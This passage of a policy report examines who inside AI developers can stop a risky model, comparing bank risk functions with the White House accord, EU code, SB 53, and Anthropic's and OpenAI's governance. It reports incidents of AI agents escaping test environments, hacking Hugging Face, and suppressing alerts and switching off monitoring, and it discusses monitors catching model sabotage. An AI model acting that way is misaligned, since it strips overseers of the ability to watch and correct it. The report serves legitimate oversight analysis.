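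Control over methods matters even more in AI than in banking because AI lacks agreed measures of risk. Berg's bank counted a loan as in default when a payment was 90 days late or the borrower was unlikely to pay. There is no such convention for deciding how dangerous a model is, as METR's widely differing figures for GPT-5.6 Sol showed. Even with banking's long-established ways of measuring risk, JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank got back within their limits by changing a model or an assumption. An AI developer would have many more choices of method, and outsiders would find it harder to say which were unreasonable.

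Finally, most of these studies measure harm to the bank, using its share price or its bad loans. A risk function that protects shareholders will also protect the public from harms that would affect both. But even a risk function as effective as the one Berg studied might overlook harm that would affect only the public, unless someone had told it to look for such harm.

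## What do laws, codes and voluntary accords require?

A large US bank that put its head of lending in charge of its risk unit would not meet the OCC's standards. An AI developer that did the equivalent would probably break no law, although in the European Union it might have to justify the arrangement. The table compares three instruments on the points that determine a risk function's authority. New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's law.

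| | White House accord | EU code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate risk function | An internal team checks controls; no rule keeps it apart from research | An executive who does not run research or product monitors risk, or the company makes another suitable arrangement | None; the company describes its own governance practices |
| Reporting line | To a board committee | To the board for whoever provides assurance; none set for the monitoring executive | None, but directors receive staff concerns every quarter |
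| Exceptions to safety limits | Not covered | None allowed, but the company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk | Not covered; the company may rewrite its limits if it publishes its reasons |
| Non-compliance | No penalty | Fines under the EU's AI Act of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation |

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. The six were the chief executives of Google, Meta, Anthropic, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’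 accord*.

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It calls on each company to set up four layers:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment, and that stop them from hacking other systems;
- an internal team that makes sure these controls work and that problems get fixed;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work;
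- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and makes sure problems get fixed.

In the accord, "independent" describes the outside evaluator and the board committee but not the internal team, so a company could staff that team with researchers who built the controls. The team does seem to have a route to the board committee, which some risk officers lack. But the accord has no rule on who appoints the team's head, who can dismiss them or what data they can see.

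The team's job is also narrower than a risk function's, which makes the second layer closer to internal audit than to a second line. If a company designs a monitor to catch 80% of sabotage attempts and it does, the team could truthfully report that the control is operating as intended. Somebody still has to decide whether 80% is good enough, and the accord does not assign that decision to anyone.

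The accord sets no safety limits, so it has no procedure for exceeding them. The board committee has a duty to "ensure" that problems get fixed, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the text does not specify what the committee must do when an auditor finds a serious problem. The committee could hold back a launch or accept a promise to fix the problem afterwards.

The accord sets no penalty for companies that ignore it, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to National Law Review, no federal agency supervises compliance, the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, and companies need not publish the audits. Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, notes that under the accord companies "should" implement the layers, although its closing lines state that each signatory is committed to doing so.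 A company that falsely told customers or investors it had all four layers might face a deception claim under other laws.

The signatories agreed that it "may make sense to codify" the steps in law, but they may not agree on how soon. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished.

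### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which include large-scale harm from weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to show that they comply. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may use other methods, and Meta declined to sign the code that year. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter assumed it would be relevant to only about 5 to 15 companies.

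The chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, divides responsibility for risk into four parts:

- **Oversight.** A board committee, or another suitable independent body, oversees how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership.** The executives who run research or product development manage the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring.** At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and is responsible for conducting risk assessments.
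- **Assurance.** A head of internal audit or someone similar tells the board whether the company's risk management is adequate, with help from outsiders where appropriate.

This is the three lines model with the board above all three. The code also explicitly separates the first two lines. The monitoring executive "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce systemic risk, such as research and product development. The code comes closer than the accord or SB 53 to requiring an independent risk function.

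However, this separation is only one of several conditions. A company that meets them all is presumed to have allocated its responsibilities properly, but one that does not can still argue that its own arrangement suits its structure. A developer whose head of research also monitored risk would lose an easy way of proving compliance, but would not automatically break the code or the law. Small and medium-sized companies need only give one executive the job of monitoring risk, and that person may also run research.

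The code leaves out much of what protects a head of risk at a bank. It has no rule on who appoints or dismisses the monitoring executive, or who sets their pay. The person who provides assurance reports to the board, but the monitoring executive could report to the chief executive alone. The code lists independence and suitable incentives for risk staff only as examples of a healthy risk culture. It is better on resources, because management has to check whether people with risk duties get enough staff, money, information and computing power. A company would therefore find it hard to defend a risk unit that relied on the research team's goodwill for computing time.

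The code does not provide for temporary waivers. A company may develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable, with a safety margin for errors such as weak elicitation of the model's capabilities. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and assess the risks again.

Under the code, each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the code does not specify who inside the company must apply them. A company that wanted to proceed despite a breach would have a reason to change its criteria, but the code makes such a change harder to hide. For every update to its safety framework, the company must keep a dated list of changes with reasons. It must also send an unredacted copy to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces these rules, within five business days of the update's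 approval. At least once a year, the company must assess how well it has followed the framework, including any lapses and the reasons for them. It must also report to the AI Office how it decided to proceed with each model.

In the earlier invented example, a developer's monitor caught 88 of 100 sabotage attempts when its limit was 95%. If that limit was in the developer's framework and the company lowered it to 85%, the AI Office would find out about a week later and could ask why, but nobody outside the project would have had to agree to the change beforehand.

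### How the EU enforces its rules

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports a maximum fine of 3% of global turnover, which would be €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission has also said it could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

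The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August, on the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and went to developers of some of the most advanced models. Mondaq lists its subjects as model safety, security, independent outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The list does not include who is responsible for risk inside the company. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, and etailment reports that the Commission is building secure test environments for this purpose.

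These requests followed incidents in which models escaped their test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. So far, enforcement has mostly followed visible failures. The code's rules on responsibility may therefore get their first real test when an investigator asks who approved the activity that led to an incident and whether anyone objected.

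### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company carries out its own processes. The law does not prescribe any particular practices, so a company could describe a chief risk officer who can veto launches or a monthly meeting chaired by the head of research.

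The law has more effect once a company has made a specific promise. If a signatory of the White House accord wrote the four layers into its California framework, failing to operate them would be a violation, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. The maximum is $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, so such a company would probably worry more about the publicity.

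SB 53 may also push companies to rewrite a safety limit when they should make a temporary exception to it. A developer that exceeds a limit in its framework violates the framework, unless the framework includes an exceptions process that permits this. If the developer changes the limit first, it only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so rewriting the limit is legally safer than openly exceeding it for two weeks. A company can avoid this problem by putting an exceptions process in the framework, including who approves exceptions and when they expire. That process would then be binding too. But a cautious lawyer might prefer a less detailed framework, because each detail can add a commitment that the company could break.

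SB 53 does more for individual risk staff than for the risk function. Its whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Staff can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate.

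Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors at least quarterly. A worried tester can therefore reach the board even if the head of risk has no direct line to it. But because reports may reach directors only once a quarter, a model could be released before they read about a concern with it. Researchers who do no risk work have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

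New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and an amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like SB 53, it requires large developers to publish and follow a framework but leaves the design of internal governance to them. Its reporting deadline is shorter, at 72 hours for a safety incident compared with 15 days for most incidents in California, and its penalties are higher, at up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act has no whistleblower section, so staff depend on the state's general labour law, which protects employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

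The RAISE Act creates an AI office within New York's Department of Financial Services. The department also supervises banks and requires them to have a chief information security officer who reports to the board at least once a year. The RAISE Act does not set a reporting line, but the department's staff are used to asking who reports to whom.

A developer can meet the European and Californian requirements with one document. METR based its example framework mainly on the EU code and partly on California's SB 53, and included a section on risk responsibilities, resources and culture. A company that used this framework as a template would promise more about its internal structure than California requires, and California could then enforce that promise.

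Congress may go further. *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that some members responded to that year's AI incidents with bills for mandatory safeguards. According to the news site Transformer, three major proposals pending in early December would each let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model is released. Such a law could strengthen a head of risk without changing reporting lines, because a chief executive who overruled an objection would still have to satisfy a regulator, who might ask to see the objection.

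### Should the law prescribe a structure?

One reason to let companies choose their own structure is that they differ so much. A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI, a body of trustees elects most of Anthropic's directors, and Google DeepMind is part of a much larger listed company. A rule that gave the same powers to "the board" would have different effects at each. At Google, those powers would go to directors who also oversee a search engine and an advertising business.

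Experience with banks is also a reason for caution. The OCC now considers its own standards too prescriptive for most banks. Balasubramanyan and colleagues found no sign that banks took less risk after the Dodd-Frank Act made them appoint risk officers, a kind of rule that a company can comply with by giving someone a title.

Critics of the accord think companies left to themselves will do too little. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, said it lets companies "define what counts as safety", and Jeannie Paterson of the University of Melbourne warned of "only minimal safeguards", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026). Competition lends this objection some support. A company that alone gives its head of risk a veto may fall weeks behind its rivals each time that person uses it. It would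 fall less far behind if its rivals had to do the same.

National Law Review suggests that the government set requirements for governance and leave most of the technical detail to companies and evaluators. It argues that a duty to have effective controls and independent testing will stay relevant longer than rules on how to build a model. This seems right, because tests of AI models can become useless within a year, while the conflict of interest between launching a product and judging its risks is much older than AI. A company's structure is also easier to inspect than its models' safety. A regulator can find out from a few documents and interviews whether the head of research controls the risk unit's budget, but needs scarce specialists to check a claim that a model is safe.

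The Dodd-Frank result is stronger evidence against requiring a post than against requiring specific powers, such as the power to refuse a loan held by the risk managers Berg studied. A law could require someone outside research to approve test plans and exceptions, and require the board's consent to dismiss that person, while letting each company decide where the job sits in the organization. A regulator would have perhaps 5 to 15 developers to supervise, so it could review each arrangement individually. California already requires companies to publish a framework and follow it. Legislators could add a short list of items that every framework must cover, starting with who can refuse an exception and who can overrule the refusal.

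## Who can stop a model at Anthropic?

In most cases, Anthropic can launch a model without the agreement of anyone outside its management. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) decide, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) learn of the decision afterwards. The trust can replace most of the directors, and the directors can overrule the chief executive, but both take time.

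### From draft to decision

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts assess the risks and write a draft. Colleagues then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the company usually also asks trusted outsiders for comments. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive the report and the criticism, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do with the models it covers. They must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

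Sending directors the criticism is a good rule because it shows them what the company's own experts doubted. But they see it after the decision, so they would have to reverse a launch to stop a model.

The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between the chief executive and the RSO. It does make the RSO responsible for approving "relevant" development and deployment decisions, so the RSO's refusal should stop a launch, which would amount to a veto. However, the policy does not specify who appoints the RSO, sets their pay or can dismiss them, so outsiders cannot tell how safely an RSO could use this veto.

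Anthropic also does not publish a Risk Report with every launch. It released Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, about three months after its August report. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis, but the policy does not explicitly require the same drafting, criticism and notification steps for that analysis. For a launch between reports, the RSO's approval may be the only one the policy requires.

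### Use inside the company

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report has a section on the review the company holds before staff start using a model. The RSP gives neither the board nor the LTBT a vote at this stage, and most of its rules on internal use apply after that use begins. If Anthropic determines that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research than any model it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. The next Risk Report must explain how the company decided to use such models and whether those decisions still look reasonable.

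The 30 days run from the determination, not from the first day of use. If staff started using a model on 1 March and the company concluded on 1 May that it was significantly riskier, the analysis would be due by 31 May. If the model had sabotaged research in its first week, that deadline would fall almost three months after the sabotage. The RSO could prevent this by refusing internal use, if internal use counts as a "relevant" deployment decision. The RSO also makes the judgement calls on what the policy means.

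Outside reviews have also come too late to hold back the models they covered. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers and four days before the date on the system card, or safety document, for Mythos 5.2.

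### When the board and the trust must agree

The main exception to management's control concerns arguments about competitors. Suppose a new model has a 1% chance each year of being used in a catastrophic attack. Rival models already create a 3% chance, and most attackers who would use the new model would otherwise use a rival's. Releasing it might then raise the total only from 3% to 3.2%, and Anthropic could argue that it should go ahead because the increase is so small.

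The policy calls this a marginal risk analysis. If it plays "a major role" in a decision to proceed, the board and the LTBT must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals, set out the benefits of going ahead, and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

This is the only point where the trust can directly refuse something management wants to do with a model. A check makes sense here because the argument appeals most to people who already want to launch.

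But the exception depends on the type of argument, not the amount of risk. If the chief executive and the RSO argued that the model's benefits justified a 1% risk, without relying on competitors, they could approve the report alone. The policy also does not specify who decides whether the comparison with rivals played a major role. A trigger based on risk would be harder to avoid. Anthropic already rates some risks as "very low" or "low", so it could require the board and the trust to approve any report with a higher rating. Management would still choose the rating, but the colleagues who criticise the draft could challenge it.

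### Which line does the RSO belong to?

Anthropic gives the RSO six main duties:

- proposing changes to the policy;
- approving relevant development and deployment decisions;
- checking major contracts against the policy;
- overseeing how the company carries out the policy, including whether it provides enough resources;
- receiving and dealing with reports of non-compliance;
- interpreting the policy.

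Checking contracts and overseeing the policy are typical second-line work, but approving a launch is not. For this reason, some banks let a chief risk officer veto a loan but not approve one. Combining launch approval with the last two duties is more worrying, because an RSO could interpret an unclear rule, approve a launch on that interpretation and then receive a complaint that the launch broke the rule.

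NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* identifies the RSO as Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's seven co-founders. He leads much of the company's safety work, according to a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That work presumably includes safeguards that launches depend on, so he may have to judge the output of teams he leads.

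He also has a large financial stake in Anthropic. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 243 million ordinary shares for McCandlish and 245 million for Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as of 30 September 2026. The two people who decide on a launch therefore gain almost equally if the launch raises the share price.

The post of risk officer, as McCandlish holds it, looks closer to the first line than the second, because he is not independent of the company's commercial success or of the safety work he oversees. He may be quite independent of Amodei personally. As a co-founder, he also understands the research and has the standing to argue with the chief executive, which a newly hired risk officer might lack.

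In a dispute over redactions in November 2026, McCandlish spoke for both Anthropic's commercial secrets and its safety. METR had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and Anthropic removed some details from the published report. McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help others speed up too. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The safety argument is reasonable, but in this case safety and commercial interest happened to favor the same decision.

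### Ways round the RSO

Staff who think Anthropic is breaking its policy can report it, anonymously or by name, to the RSO or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate, and Anthropic must tell it promptly about any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The company also promises to protect staff from retaliation for reporting, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them raising safety concerns in public. In February 2026 Anthropic gave staff a way to make informal enquiries about possible violations.

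These channels cover only non-compliance with the RSP. Because the RSP now contains few fixed limits, a launch could be reckless without violating it. A tester who considered a launch reckless might therefore have no violation to report, but could comment on the next Risk Report or use the channel that California's SB 53 requires for reports of catastrophic danger.

Another check is that many employees can read the full Risk Report. Until July 2026, Anthropic's policy was to give an unredacted copy to all staff with regular security clearance. Anthropic now commits to giving one to at least 200 employees, and a minimally redacted version to the rest of that group. It said some information was sensitive enough to restrict more tightly as the company grew. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September, according to thezvi, so the minimum of 200 is just under 4% of its staff.

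A serious flaw in the report would be hard to hide from even 200 readers. But they cannot block a decision, and the policy does not specify who chooses them. Their value as a check would depend on whether they included people who had tested the models and people with no stake in the launch.

### What the trust can do

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic created it to make directors balance shareholders' interests against the public's when the consequences would reach far beyond the company. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) explains that the trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

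In April 2026 the company gave the trust more power to obtain information. The trust now receives regular briefings on training, test results and safeguards. It can demand an external review of all or part of a Risk Report, in public or in private, and must approve the choice of reviewers, so management cannot refuse a review or pick a friendly reviewer on its own. The trust can also comment publicly at the end of the *Public Benefit Report*, which Anthropic (2026) plans to publish every year.

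The trust has greater but less direct power over people. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October for its stock market listing, the trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. It cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It also has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

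If the trustees read a Risk Report and thought the chief executive and the RSO had made a dangerous decision, they could demand an external review, for which the policy allows about a month. They could press the directors to act on the review and replace those who refused. The new board could then dismiss the chief executive or order the company to withdraw the model. This would probably take well over a month, and the model could be in use throughout. The trust's influence therefore depends mostly on whether management expects the trustees to act. A chief executive who believed they would replace directors might consult them before a contentious launch.

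### The board and its safety committee

Anthropic's board has a two-member safety and risk committee, KSL reports. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a White House official in the first Trump administration. The trust elected both of them, so neither owes his seat to management. Novartis has to prove its products safe before selling them, which gives Narasimhan useful experience, though not in AI.

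The committee seems well suited to receive the reports that the White House accord calls for. But the RSP, which predates the accord, does not mention the committee and refers only to the board as a whole. Unless its own rules let it stop a launch, the committee can only question one and try to persuade the full board to stop it.

The trust's directors could have had difficulty reversing a launch in October 2026. According to loops, the board had seven seats, four of them for directors whom the trust elects, and one of those four was vacant. The other three seats were held by Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, the president; and Yasmin Razavi, whom investors had elected. The vacancy reduced the trust's four-to-three majority to an even split, and the chief executive had the right to break ties. If the trust's three directors had voted to reverse a launch and the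 other three had voted to keep it, Dario Amodei could apparently have broken the tie in favour of his own decision. The trust could restore its majority by filling the seat.

### The founders' votes

The listing adds another centre of power. The filing describes five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from rights to profits.

| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share on general matters |
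| N | Strategic business partners | None, unless the law requires it |
| T | The LTBT | Election and removal of a majority of directors |
| F | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of the total on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters only |

Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can control it. The chief executive and the RSO hold two of the seven votes. Popular AI reports that if the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders.

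The founders' control can end, though perhaps not soon. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* explains that if fewer than three founders remain at the company for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which the founders' and employees' special shares disappear. The process takes about 18 months and starts only once at least five founders have left.

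Investors can also override the trust. Fortune (2026) reported in June, before the filing, that a supermajority of them could terminate it. loops found no such provision in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement is not public, so outsiders could not check how large the supermajority must be.

According to thezvi, the new structure lets the founders overrule the trust only with the employees' support. That requirement is a real safeguard, partly because employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. Pledging shares reduces an employee's personal interest in a high share price, although the charity still benefits from one. But in a dispute over a launch, the founders would be asking for votes from people who work for them and may have helped to build the model.

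### Protection from investors, and from everyone else

Anthropic defends this structure mainly by arguing that ordinary shareholders might push for quick profits at the expense of safety. The filing, as quoted by KSL, describes the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". With 50.1% of the general votes, they can ignore a shareholder campaign to launch faster. The company also warns investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for the sake of its public purpose.

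Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that staying at the front lets Anthropic pull other developers towards safer practices. He writes that the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and that it would stop if it believed nobody could build AI safely. He may well mean it, but stopping would depend on management recognising the danger.

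The founders' votes protect them just as well from shareholders who think they are moving too fast. Popular AI objects that the structure concentrates authority in a small group. thezvi thinks the Long-Term Benefit Trust looks like a good body for governance but not for AI safety. That seems partly right, since the trustees can order a technical review but may struggle on their own to reject a confident argument from the Responsible Scaling Officer.

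thezvi also draws attention to a deeper conflict. By thezvi's reading, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals if it does not succeed. The same ability is one of the dangers for which the RSP sets a threshold, so a result that calls for more caution is also evidence that the business plan is working.

### A threshold without a stop

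Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic announced it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not meet the threshold. The two judgements are compatible because the earlier one covered only that model, not the company's research as a whole.

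Under the RSP, the determination calls for ambitious security projects, closer monitoring of AI development and more thorough alignment tests, but it does not require anyone to stop work. The policy's few commitments to delay a model also depend on what competitors are doing.

Even the duty to get an external review is open to interpretation. A review is required when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model past the threshold, but Anthropic based its determination on future models. The RSO would normally decide whether any current model is past the threshold. The trust can demand a review without settling that question.

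UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic was considering a change to the RSP to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. Anthropic had also admitted that it did not always notice a significant acceleration at once. If the RSP required human approval at particular stages of development, the RSO and the board would have a definite rule to enforce.

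### Which powers are independent of management?

At Anthropic, none of the three powers a risk function needs is fully independent of management. Reporting to the board comes closest, because the trust can demand an outside review without management's consent and staff can take a complaint about the RSO to a director. Power over exceptions is independent only when the case for proceeding relies heavily on competitors' risks. Management controls the tests. Its staff design them, and the chief executive and the RSO decide whether the results are good enough.

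## Who can stop a model at OpenAI?

OpenAI's chief executive decides whether to launch a model, but the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop the launch even when the model is within every safety limit. The SSC does not answer to the chief executive. It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the business. Anthropic's published policy gives no committee an equivalent power. It is less clear whether the SSC can stop a training run or a test, such as the one during which agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

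### From test results to a decision

The table shows who does what under the latest published version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the company's 2025 undertakings to California.

| Body | Job | Who appoints it | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and preparedness teams | Test models and safeguards | Management | Can pause a suspicious run, but cannot refuse a launch |
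| Safety Advisory Group (SAG) | Judges the results and recommends what to do | Chief executive or a delegate | None |
| Chief executive or a delegate | Decides, and accepts any remaining risk | The company's board | Full |
| SSC | Oversees safety and security | The Foundation's board | Can halt a release |

Before a launch, staff run automated tests on the model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI has set in advance as a sign of dangerous capability. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) in a Capabilities Report. The SAG can find that the model has crossed a capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an assessment by outside experts. The SAG also considers other evidence, such as how sound the tests were, so the scores alone do not decide the finding.

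If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG also gets a Safeguards Report on how the model could cause severe harm, which safeguards would prevent it, how well they work and how much risk remains. The SAG can then recommend the launch, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stricter conditions. It is supposed to keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible while still reducing the risk. That is reasonable to ask of an adviser, but it means the SAG considers disruption to the business before the chief executive does.

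The chief executive can reject the SAG's advice or decide without it. The framework rules out a "filibuster", so the SAG cannot block a launch by withholding its opinion. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. But the chief executive makes the final decision on what is sufficient, so a launch against the SAG's advice could still count as keeping the promise. In that case, OpenAI would not have to record an exception to the limit or set an end date for one.

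Such a launch would at least be hard to hide from staff. OpenAI records the SAG's decisions and reasons, and any employee can ask for a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information. Employees can also report suspected violations of the framework, though OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 may make some hesitate.

### Who sits on the SAG?

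OpenAI created the SAG and a dedicated Preparedness team in the first version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023). The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and picks its chair, who makes any final decision on the group's behalf. A chief executive who disliked a member's advice could therefore let that member's term expire instead of dismissing them. Under the bank standards, by contrast, the board approves the appointment and removal of the head of risk.

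The framework does not name these company leaders. It does not exclude heads of research or product, or require members to stand aside when the SAG reviews their own team's work. Some members therefore probably come from the teams they review. They would understand the models well but would also share their colleagues' interest in a launch.

OpenAI has also moved the teams that prepare the evidence closer to research. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety, left in July 2026. OpenAI put the safety department under Amelia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, according to Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that the merger would give safety engineers an earlier say in model development, product design and launches. He may well be right, and an earlier say could prevent more harm than a late objection,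 but safety staff now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research.

OpenAI kept a separate head of preparedness, whose job is to anticipate and reduce the most severe risks. The framework does not mention this post, so the holder's authority depends on what management chooses to delegate, even though the job sounds like that of a chief risk officer.

### The rewrite announced in August 2026

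On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company was tightening sandboxes, network access and permissions across its research systems. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI would also monitor more of the development process, build in safeguards earlier, and use more computing power to understand how its models reason. None of these technical changes moves a decision from one body to another. OpenAI had apparently not published the new version by early December, so the April 2025 rules on who decides still seem to apply.

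OpenAI's framework is out of date. Not For Private Gain (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, points out that the framework predates that change and leaves out the SSC's power to halt a release. The framework also has no standard for safeguards on models at the "Critical" level. It calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has written one, which OpenAI had expected to do before any model reached that level.

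Astra may have reached that point before OpenAI had specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI then applied stricter rules to work on the model, including isolated test environments and better protection for its weights, so it could argue that it had now specified them. Not For Private Gain replies that the company was improvising. Both can be true, but OpenAI set the conditions for continuing after it knew which model would have to meet them.

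The chief executive also has the final say on the new framework. The SAG reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which goes through the same process as a launch recommendation. The board can reverse the decision but does not have to approve it first, whereas Anthropic's board must approve changes to that company's policy. The SSC may have a say in a change this important under its contract with OpenAI, but the contract is not public.

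OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, to comply with SB 53 and the EU code. California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this one. It applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where a model might get round the company's oversight. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the *Preparedness Framework*, because it leaves out the promise to halt development at the Critical level and the SAG's responsibility for judging thresholds and safeguards. If this reading is correct, OpenAI could probably bypass the SAG without breaking SB 53.

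### From research to staff use to release

The safety review between research and internal deployment deserves as much attention as the one before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes. Once a model is in internal use, employees can connect it to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and the company's own systems, ITHome reports. OpenAI then depends more on the model behaving well and on live monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

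In its November 2026 account of these stages, OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. The *Preparedness Framework* is firmer, requiring the SAG to review every deployment the framework covers. These deployments include every frontier model meant for release, as well as AI agents for staff use only that are substantially more capable than earlier ones.

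The softer wording may be harmless, since the account describes many decisions, most of them presumably too small for the SAG, and "may" is a natural word for a summary. The wording could also be an early sign that the new framework will make the SAG's review optional. OpenAI could settle the question by listing in the new framework the decisions that must go to the SAG.

The SAG currently decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. This is one of its more useful powers, because a team in a hurry could otherwise describe a new model as a minor update and skip the review.

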